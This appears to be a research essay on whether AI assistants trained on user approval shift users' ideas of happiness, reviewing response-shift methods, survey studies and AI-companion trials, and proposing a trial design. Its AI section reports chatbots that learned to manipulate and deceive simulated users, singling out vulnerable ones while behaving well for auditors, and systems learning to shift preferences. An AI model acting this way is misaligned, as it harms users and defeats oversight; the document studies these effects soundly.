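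Mara would give the same three answers if her life and her standard had both stayed the same and she remembered January as worse than it was. People often work out a past state instead of recalling it. They may start from how things are now and apply a theory about how much they have changed, as Vanier and colleagues explain. Mara has paid for the assistant all year, so she presumably expects to find that it helped. If she is at 6 now and assumes she has improved, she may conclude that she was at about 4 in January.

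A new conception of happiness could also have led Mara to rate January a 4. She had plenty of pages but little ease that month, so if she now wants ease, she would rate it low however strictly she grades. The corrected gain is also the difference between two December answers and doesn't use what she said in January. Any influence the assistant has had on how she sees her past therefore directly affects the correction.

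How people value a life can depend on whether they are still living it. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, asked current and former patients how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without one. Former patients put a lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they coped, or they may have judged by the standards of people who are well again. Bykvist's view gives authority to the person leading the life, so it favors the current patients' answer.

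*Item response theory and factor analysis* reports a then-test with 381 breast cancer patients. Six months after surgery, their answers showed significant recalibration on 11 of the 22 dimensions of quality of life. But patients with a high quality of life tended to rate their earlier state slightly lower in retrospect, and those with a low quality of life slightly higher. Forgetting could produce the same pattern, since people who are unsure how they felt may guess near the middle of the scale.

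### Patterns across many answers

A method developed by the psychometrician Frans Oort doesn't rely on memory. It requires many people to answer the same set of questions at least twice. Suppose a company asks a thousand users to rate their progress, their ease, their friendships and so on. A statistical model treats each answer as a reflection of an overall level of happiness, h, which nobody observes directly:

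answer = intercept + loading × h + leftover variation.

If the January equation for progress is 2 + 0.8h, users with an overall level of 5 rate their progress at 6 on average. The method then looks for changes in the equation.

| December equation for progress | Average answer when h = 5 | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0.8h | 6 | No response shift |
| 1 + 0.8h | 5 | Recalibration: users grade their progress more strictly |
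| 4 + 0.4h | 6 | Reprioritization: progress counts for less |
| 6 + 0h | 6 | Reconceptualization: progress is no longer part of happiness |

A change in the leftover variation also counts as recalibration, of a kind that affects some levels of the scale more than others.

These interpretations can be wrong. If the assistant takes over half the work, users may correctly report less progress of their own, and the intercept will fall although nobody has become stricter. The loading measures how closely progress goes along with overall happiness, which isn't quite the same as how much people care about progress. Prati and Senik (2026) object in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that a study using this approach confused stricter grading with changed priorities. The method also describes groups, so if half the users came to care more about progress and half came to care less, the average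 loading might not change.

### Fixed descriptions of other people's lives

Another check uses *vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. The description stays the same, so if Mara gives it an 8 in January and a 6 in December, the change must come from her.

Researchers disagree about what a change in vignette ratings means. Economists usually treat it as a change in how people use the scale, and *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) reports that studies using vignettes typically find modest effects of this kind. But *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists vignettes as a way to detect reprioritization. With a single vignette, either interpretation could be right.

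Two vignettes are more informative. Suppose Ines translates ten pages and goes to bed tired, while Ruth has an easy day and gets nothing done. In January, Mara gives Ines an 8 and Ruth a 5. If Mara then becomes a stricter grader, both scores might fall, say to 6 and 3, but Ines will stay ahead, because relabelling a scale can't reverse the order of the things on it. If Ines falls to 4 and Ruth rises to 8, stricter or more lenient grading can't explain the change. The scores in the ten-session example reverse in this way, so recalibration alone can't explain them.

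A reversal still doesn't prove that Mara has redefined happiness. She may now imagine that Ines is miserable because she herself would be in Ines's place. The descriptions should therefore include how Ines and Ruth feel, so that Mara has less to fill in from her own life.

### What studies of patients have found

The 2023 review by Sawatzky and colleagues covers 150 studies that looked for response shift in patients' answers. Of the 4,868 possible effects the studies tested, 793 (16%) showed a response shift, about three times what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Although 130 of the studies (87%) found at least one effect, that figure is less informative because they tested an average of 32 effects each. A study that ran 32 independent tests at that threshold would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one effect by luck.

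The shifts were mostly small. The median recalibration was usually between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the medians for reprioritization and reconceptualization rarely exceeded 0.15. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, recalibration would usually be about half a point and the other two rarely more than 0.3 of a point. *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* (Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2006 meta-analysis of 19 then-test studies also found generally small effects.

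So recalibration seems to be larger on average than changes in what people count as a good life. But a small average can hide large changes in a few people. If one patient in ten shifts by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest don't change, the average is 0.15. Circumstances also matter. Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues note that response shift is less likely in chronically ill patients whose health is stable. They also describe a comparison of epilepsy treatments in which patients who had surgery came to give less weight to worry about seizures and more to their social lives. This change in priorities has an obvious cause, since surgery is meant to stop the seizures.

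Patients' ratings can also stay high because they do feel all right. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people and asked about their mood at random moments over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. Answers about the present moment depend little on memory or on theories of what makes a good life. The patients might still have graded their moods more leniently, but the simplest explanation is that most of them had got used to dialysis. Adaptation isn't always so complete. Prati and Senik point out that accident victims in a 1978 study were significantly less happy than a comparison group, although the study is often cited as evidence that such victims fully recover their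 happiness.

Peter Ubel, who worked on both the dialysis and the colostomy studies, later criticised the idea of response shift. In *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010) argue that the term lumps together measurement errors, such as recalibration, and real causes of change in quality of life, such as adapting to an illness. If a dialysis patient's rating rises because she grades more leniently, a researcher should correct it, but if it rises because she has adapted, correcting it would erase a real improvement. Ubel and his colleagues propose dropping the term and discussing recalibration and adaptation separately.

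In their 2021 synthesis, Vanier and colleagues keep the term "response shift" but separate quality of life from the questionnaire that measures it. If adapting to an illness makes a patient's life better, they count that as a change in quality of life, not as response shift. They also reject the label "measurement error" because they consider response shift systematic rather than random.

This keeps most of what Ubel and his colleagues wanted, except the change of vocabulary. It works well for recalibration and adaptation, but Mara's new idea of a good day doesn't fit easily into either category.

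### Whether whole populations have changed their scales

A similar dispute has developed over national surveys. Richer people say they are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people in the same country do, yet average satisfaction in many countries has barely changed over decades of economic growth. This is the *Easterlin paradox*, named after the economist Richard Easterlin. One explanation is that people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they feel no better. Another is *rescaling*, in which they do feel better but grade their lives more strictly.

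Prati and Senik state the difference formally. Let c be a person's circumstances, a her aspirations, h how satisfied she feels, and f how she turns that feeling into a number. Under the first explanation, her rating is f(h(c, a)), so her aspirations affect how she feels. Under rescaling, it is f(h(c), a), so they affect only how she reports the feeling. Both can produce the same flat line in a survey.

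Prati and Senik apply the logic of the then-test to surveys of Americans from 1959 to 2008 to see what rescaling would imply. In 1959, people placed their lives at 6.58 on average, on a ladder from 0 to 10. In 1964, another sample placed their lives at 6.81 but put themselves five years earlier at only 5.92, which is 0.66 below what people had said in 1959. Some of the gap is probably faulty memory, so Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to recall how they had rated their lives just two weeks before, too short a time for their standards to change much. The recalled ratings were 0.12 too low. Subtracting this leaves 0.54, which they attribute to a stricter standard. If the whole scale had moved up by that amount, the real gain from 1959 to 1964 would be 0.77 instead of 0.23.

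Such corrections add up over the whole period. If the bottom of the ladder stayed fixed while the top rose, the average for 2008 would be 17.2 on the 1959 scale. Prati and Senik don't believe that happiness grew that much. They regard full rescaling and no rescaling as implausible extremes and think the truth is probably between them.

The method can also lower the estimate of people's happiness. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in retrospect they rated 2018 much higher than people had at the time, which implies that satisfaction had really fallen by about two points. A fall is more plausible than the war having made no difference.

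The answer depends heavily on the assumption that memory is off by the same amount whether people look back two weeks or five years. Prati and Senik tested this with income and found similar average errors for one year and two. But people can check their past income on a payslip, and they have no similar record of their past contentment. Someone who believes that life generally gets better may also rate the past lower the further back it is.

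The correction can also treat a change of meaning as a change of scale. In German data from the 1980s, people's reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points on average after the birth of a child. With one version of the correction, it rose by 0.20. This would mean that new parents are happier but rate their satisfaction more strictly. Prati and Senik acknowledge, however, that a child may change what people think the best possible life consists of. If so, the parents' two ratings don't measure the same thing, and a more accurate conversion wouldn't help.

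Some people notice a change in their own scale. In a survey of 1,627 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than it had been five years before, 20% said it was lower, and the rest said it was about the same. "Higher" could mean more of the same things or a different kind of life.

Harrison looked for rescaling without relying on people's memories. If the distance from 0 to 10 now covers more happiness, a given life event should move people's ratings by fewer points. Harrison used about 650,000 observations from a German survey that ran from 1991 to 2022, and measured how much five life events changed people's ratings over that period. On average, these effects shrank by about 35%. If these events still affect happiness as much as they did, and a rating of 0 still means the same thing, a recent rating of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

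Losing a job used to lower satisfaction by about 0.6 points and now lowers it by about 0.3, but the effects of separation and of a partner's death stayed roughly the same once Harrison allowed for age. Harrison attributes the lack of change to limited data, since the estimate for a partner's death is compatible with anything from a 72% increase to a 47% decrease. Losing a job may also have become less painful, or priorities may have changed. If having a job has become a smaller part of what Germans mean by a good life, losing one would lower their satisfaction scores by less without any stretching of the scale.

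*A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) gives a reason to expect scales to be fairly stable. People who answer a survey want to be understood, so they use the scale as they expect everyone else to. Plant compares them to strangers who have to meet in New York without being able to arrange a place or time, and who tend to choose Grand Central Station at noon. With a scale, the obvious choice is to let the ends stand for the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice and to make the steps equal. Plant finds that the limited existing evidence supports this.

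The argument works better against private drift than against a change everyone makes together. If people come to believe that the best lives are better than they used to be, the obvious meaning of a 10 may rise for all of them. The argument also applies less to Mara and her assistant than to a survey, because an assistant that learns how she uses numbers gives her little reason to stick to the common scale.

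### When the word or its boundary moves

The history of the word "happiness" is evidence of a change in meaning unrelated to rating scales. Oishi, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures*, studied dictionaries from 30 nations, American dictionaries since 1850 and US presidents' State of the Union addresses since 1790. Across cultures and periods, the most common definition of happiness was good luck and favourable external conditions. In American English, definitions that refer to inner feelings replaced this definition.

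This shows that the meaning of happiness can change a great deal over generations, even without AI, but not that people came to care about different things. Americans in 1800 presumably liked feeling good, and Americans today still like being lucky, even if they no longer call it happiness.

A concept's boundary can also move within an hour. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about this or paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened when people judged faces and threatening ones became rare, and when they judged research proposals and unethical ones became rare.

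Mara's assistant could have a similar effect. If it removed most of the strain from her evenings, she might start to count a slow kettle as a strain. She would then be judging her evenings more strictly because they had become easier. This is closer to recalibration than to a new conception, since participants in the dots experiment still thought that being blue was a matter of colour and only changed which shades they counted as blue. But the experiments lasted minutes, and judging a dot is a much smaller matter than judging one's life.

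### Telling the two apart in users of an AI system

To find out which kind of change an assistant causes, researchers would have to start before people get it. They could ask volunteers to rate Ines and Ruth and to describe a life that deserves a 10. They could also borrow from an interview method that Sébille and colleagues describe, in which people name the five areas that matter most to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them. A lottery would then decide who gets the assistant immediately and who waits a year. After the year, a human interviewer, rather than the assistant, would ask both groups the same questions again.

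| Question | If only the scale has moved | If the meaning has moved |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are Ines and Ruth? | Scores change, but Ines stays ahead | Ruth may overtake Ines |
| How would you divide the 100 points? | About as before | Points move from progress to ease, or the list changes |
| What would a 10 look like? | The same kind of life, with more or less in it | A different kind of life |

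The group that waits would show how much people would have changed without the assistant. If the assistant shifts people's priorities by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, near the top of the usual range in patients, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

No single row of the table is conclusive. Someone whose translation is going well may give more points to sleep because she needs help there, not because progress matters less to her. Interviewers could ask about this directly. One question Sébille and colleagues list is whether a "good" day means something different now, and Mara may be able to answer it even if she hadn't noticed the change.

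Researchers should also ask Mara whether she would rather have Ruth's life or Ines's, which avoids the word "happiness". If she calls Ruth happier but would still rather be Ines, she has changed how she uses the word without changing her priorities. The developers could then keep the old target and stop calling it happiness.

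## Do AI systems change what people want from life?

Patients and survey respondents can change what they count as a good life, but nobody was training a system on their answers. For Mara's story to really happen, an assistant trained on users' approval would have to learn to win it by changing them, and they would have to change in response. Most of the experiments below test only one of these steps. Experiments on the first step use simulated people, while experiments on the second use real people but systems whose behaviour the researchers set by hand.

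### Learning to change the judges

In one of Krueger and colleagues' toy tests from 2020, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses slightly above 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero in the next round. This guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the error on the other number in the next round, so it lowers the total expected error whenever that other number's variance is above 0.25.

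Ordinary learners, which adjust after each round to the error they just made, kept guessing zero. The researchers then added their outer process, which copies the learners that do best over several rounds. With it, learners often made the bad guess, even though the standard for a good prediction had not changed.

The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender. With the outer process, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the mix of users changed more for the same level of accuracy. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from its own changes. This worked in the toy tests but not in the recommender.

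The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about whether real readers change. It does show that a training method can find and exploit such drift if it exists. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained a simulated recommender for long-term engagement, and it also learned to shift its users' preferences.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable user. Extra safety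 training and automatic filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

This is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation. But the simulated users had no lives that could go better or worse, and a chatbot can deceive someone into giving it a good rating without changing what she wants.

### What people approve of

With more recent models, researchers can at least check whether real people reward AI behaviour that might change them. Anthropic did this in a 2026 study of conversations with its model Claude. It describes a conversation as having "disempowerment potential" if it could leave the user with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that aren't really her own, or actions that don't fit her values. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than usual.

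The pattern partly reversed when there were signs that the potential harm had actually occurred. Ratings fell below the usual level if users seemed to have taken on distorted value judgments or acted against their own values. But they stayed high if users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. So a company that waited to see whether users regretted a conversation before counting their thumbs up would catch some of the harm, but would miss harm that users never notice. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

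Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled versions of a chatbot on a personal problem. One version affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. A majority (54.6%) said they would most want to keep talking to the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

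*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores rose by nearly a point a year. The researchers suggest that training on people's preferences in single, short conversations may be one reason. Anthropic, however, reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. Both can be true, since a model can be warm without agreeing with everything the user says.

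None of this shows that a recent model has learned to change its users. A model can win people's approval by being pleasant, without changing them.

### A month with warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues also ran a trial of how such models affect people. For four weeks, 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, talked to a version of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The versions differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or confiding in the user.

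To control this, the researchers used a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity that they had trained to correspond to relationship-seeking. They could add it to make the model warmer or subtract it to make the model colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

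In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounts for slightly more than half of the change, while ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17. Participants may have got bored with the relationship-seeking versions or come to expect more of them, but the ratings don't show which.

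What people wanted didn't follow what they liked. Over the month, participants' sadness at parting was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, their wish for future AI companionship was 5.83 points higher, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later. The version they had talked to made no detectable difference.

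The researchers sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed. Both had risen for 45% of participants, but 23% had come to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person ended up in that second group for every 23 who got a warmer version instead of a colder one. These results call for some caution because the researchers measured wanting by sadness at parting, which rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model. People can be sorry that something is ending without having wanted it more all along.

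Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model's warmth was set to about +0.5. A developer who tuned the model only for engagement would therefore end up near the setting that also made people most attached to it. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at about +0.28.

The month of conversations produced no discernible gain in emotional health. The estimated difference between warmer and colder versions was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People felt a little better right after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect faded over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A rough comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that talking about policy helped people and talking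 about their problems made no difference.

Participants with relationship-seeking versions also saw the AI more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14.48 points, although people on average still rated it closer to a tool. These participants were 4.93 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious.

The trial measured mood, wants and beliefs. The wants concerned AI itself, and a stronger wish to talk to a chatbot may be a new way of meeting an old wish for company. Someone's conception of happiness would change if she came to see talking to a chatbot as part of living well, or stopped caring whether her company was human. The trial's health questionnaires couldn't detect such a change because they use a fixed definition of emotional and social health. Someone who no longer thought that seeing friends mattered would still get a low score for not seeing them.

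People can also be strongly attached to an AI without changing their idea of a good life. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions in February 2023, and the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13% to 38%. After OpenAI replaced a warm version of ChatGPT with a cooler one in August 2025, the share in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. These posts are evidence of mood among unusually keen users. They don't show that the users' idea of a good life had changed, since people also grieve over more ordinary losses, such as the closing of a local pub.

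"Attachment" may be too strong a word for how people relate to AI. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can be meaningful to people, but judged that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

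### A higher standard for friends

Ibrahim and colleagues may have found a change in people's standards. They assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o four times a week, and the fourth did not. One of the three used a version that affirmed them, another a version that challenged them, and the other a neutral version. People with the affirming version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7, and people with the neutral version rated theirs 5.70. Yet those with the affirming version spent about as much time with other people and didn't feel significantly less understood by them.

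People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrowing statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that getting effortless understanding from an AI leads people to expect more from friends and family.

If they are right, this is mostly recalibration. Mara's dinner with her sister is as good as ever, but she rates it lower because she now compares it with an assistant that never needs anything explained twice. Her lower rating would also be a small example of the aspiration treadmill, which Kahneman abandoned as a general account of life satisfaction.

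But her dinners could also have got worse. In another of the studies, people who had just discussed a problem with the affirming version felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. If Mara arrives at dinner with nothing left to discuss, she may enjoy it less even if her standard hasn't changed. The researchers tested another possible explanation, that an affirming AI leads people to blame their friends in a conflict, and found no sign of this after a single conversation.

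The researchers could have asked participants to rate the same described friendship before and after the three weeks, to tell whether their standards had become stricter or their dinners had become duller. Even a clear result would have concerned only one part of life. The difference in satisfaction was also modest, at a fifth of a standard deviation, and the affirming version improved people's general mood no more than the other two did.

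### Two weeks without AI

Most people don't use AI mainly for company, so the effects of ordinary use matter too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users, 84% of whom said they used it most often for productivity. They assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether people were sending messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

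Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. Its members also reported more in-person contact and more social support, and didn't work noticeably less. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI, such as how to cook a dish. So an assistant that only answers questions may still change someone's social life, much as the idiom-finder changed Mara's idea of a good day without gaining anything from it.

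Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group also reported feeling more competent and autonomous. They said they were using AI less than the other group, although the usage records some of them shared didn't show a significant difference.

These effects are small, and the evidence for them isn't very strong. Zhao and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The analysis accounts for this only if the dropouts resembled the people who stayed in ways the data can capture. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not hold for people who would refuse.

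The experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. It measured feelings and behaviour but didn't ask people what they thought a good life was, so someone who was less lonely after two weeks may have had the same idea of happiness as before and been closer to it. One result suggests that the effects of AI build up over time. Stopping reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, while daily minutes of use made no difference.

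### Claude users over six months

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) finds that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about satisfaction with life, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and matched their answers to records of their use (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026).

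People who used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge but only 0.17 for life satisfaction, so how deliberately people used AI predicted about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Deliberate use may be good for people, or people whose lives are going well may be more inclined to describe their actions as deliberate.

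Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months. Ratings of capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds. Anthropic found that increases in Claude use didn't explain the fall, and noted that many young people start a course or a job in September. They may have become less capable or begun to compare themselves with more capable people. It isn't possible to distinguish these explanations from the survey responses, because respondents had no fixed descriptions to rate.

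A few outside researchers had reservations, according to Faisal. Jon-Patrick Allem of Rutgers University objected that Anthropic had written its own questions instead of using established ones. Only 28% of the March group answered in September, and the company was studying its own customers. The survey measured how people judged their lives at two points but didn't test whether they meant the same thing by happiness both times.

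Anthropic's study of disempowerment addresses values more directly. It covered about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, which another Claude model rated automatically. About 1 in 2,100 had severe potential for what the company calls value judgment distortion, and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. Its example would count as reprioritization, since someone who cares about creative fulfilment is deciding whether to leave a job and begins to give more weight to titles and pay after talking to Claude.

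In typical cases, Claude told users what to prioritise in a relationship or called someone's behaviour toxic. Users had usually asked for these judgements and accepted them with little resistance. Potential for disempowerment of all kinds was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

These figures count conversations that could change someone's values. The company saw only snapshots, so it couldn't tell whether people's values did change. Its definition also depends on a choice of anchor. A shift counts as a distortion if it leads people away from the values they "actually hold", which in practice usually means those they had before the conversation. But if the person in the example had never thought seriously about money and now had a child to support, giving more weight to pay could be an improvement.

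### The effect of use and the effect of optimisation

Some of the changes in Mara would occur with any assistant that was good at its job. If she stops asking her sister about idioms because the assistant is quicker, that is an effect of use. An effect of optimisation is a further change that occurs because training favoured whatever raised her ratings, including changing her. A developer can reduce effects of optimisation by training for something else, but effects of use may remain even when training does not reward changing her.

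| Study | What differed between the people compared | Nearest measure to a conception of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth of the model, set by a steering vector | Wish for AI companionship |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirmation by the model, set by instructions and filtering | Satisfaction with social interactions |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day or fourteen without AI | Loneliness, competence and autonomy |
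| Anthropic, survey | Users' own habits | Life satisfaction at two points |
| Anthropic, conversations | What users and Claude happened to discuss | Replies that could displace a user's values |

None of these studies measured people's conception of happiness or varied the training objective. The study in which people gave up ChatGPT can't separate the effect of losing a useful tool from the effect of how that tool was trained. The two trials with adjusted models show that a model's manner affects people, but the researchers chose that manner. Krueger's and Williams's experiments did vary the training, but with simulated users.

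Training on approval produces flattery in simulations, and flattery makes people slightly less satisfied with their friends. It is therefore plausible that training on approval lowers people's satisfaction with their friends, but the tactics that work on a simulated user may not work on Mara. She may also get tired of them, as people partly did with the warmer models. And being less satisfied with friends is very different from having a new idea of what friends are for.

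### A trial that varies the training objective

Researchers could test the whole sequence by extending the year-long trial with hard-working Ines and easygoing Ruth. They would randomly assign volunteers to four groups. A human interviewer who didn't know which group anyone was in would ask the volunteers the same questions about the two lives and their own priorities before and after the year.

| Group | What its members get for the year |
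|---|---|
| Waiting | No assistant |
| Plain | An assistant with no training on its users' ratings |
| Rotating | An assistant trained on ratings, with a different copy each session |
| Staying | An assistant trained on ratings, with the same copy all year |

Comparing the plain group with the waiting group would show the effect of using the AI. Comparing the rotating group with the plain group would show what training to please adds when each copy is judged only on its current session. In the staying group, a copy could also gain later from having changed its users. In both trained groups, the developers would periodically replace the worst-rated copies with variations on the best.

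The rotation is Krueger's context swapping. A copy that soothes Mara while she still has her first conception of happiness loses points, and if it then moves on, another copy gets the later gains. The copies would have to move on quickly, because soothing starts to bring gains from the fourth session in the ten-session example. Each new copy would also need the previous one's notes on Mara, or the rotating group would have worse assistants. Context swapping failed in the simulated recommender, so the researchers should first use a simulation of this trial to test whether it removes the advantage of changing people.

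A single training run for each objective wouldn't be enough, because one run might happen to produce an unusually soothing assistant. The researchers would need several independent runs per group, and this raises the number of volunteers, since people who share a run will tend to change in similar ways. The estimate of 700 people per group, for a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, assumes that everyone's result is independent. If each run serves 70 people and 1% of the variation in results comes from differences between runs, that number has to be multiplied by

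1 + (70 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.69,

which gives about 1,180 people and 17 runs per group. If the incentive to change people adds only half as large a shift, the trial needs about four times as many of each. That is expensive, but within reach of a company with millions of users.

The interviewer should also follow up with people who stop using their assistant, so that a shift in a group's answers caused by people leaving isn't mistaken for people changing their minds. At the end, everyone could go without an assistant for a month and then answer the questions again, to show whether any new priorities last.

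If Ruth overtakes Ines about equally often in the three groups with assistants, but not in the waiting group, then using an assistant changes what people count as a good life, however the assistant was trained. Removing the incentive to change people won't prevent this. If Ruth overtakes Ines mainly in the staying group, the incentive is the main cause, and developers have a reason to rotate copies or find a better way of removing it. If people in every group report happier lives but still rate Ines above Ruth and would still rather be Ines, there is little sign that their priorities have changed, though their ratings of their own lives may have changed for other reasons.

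The staying group is hard to justify ethically, because the researchers would be training an assistant in a way they suspect may change people's priorities. They would have to tell volunteers this, let them leave at any time, and stop the trial if people were being harmed. Volunteers who know about the risk may watch for it and resist, in which case the trial would underestimate the effect on users who haven't been warned.
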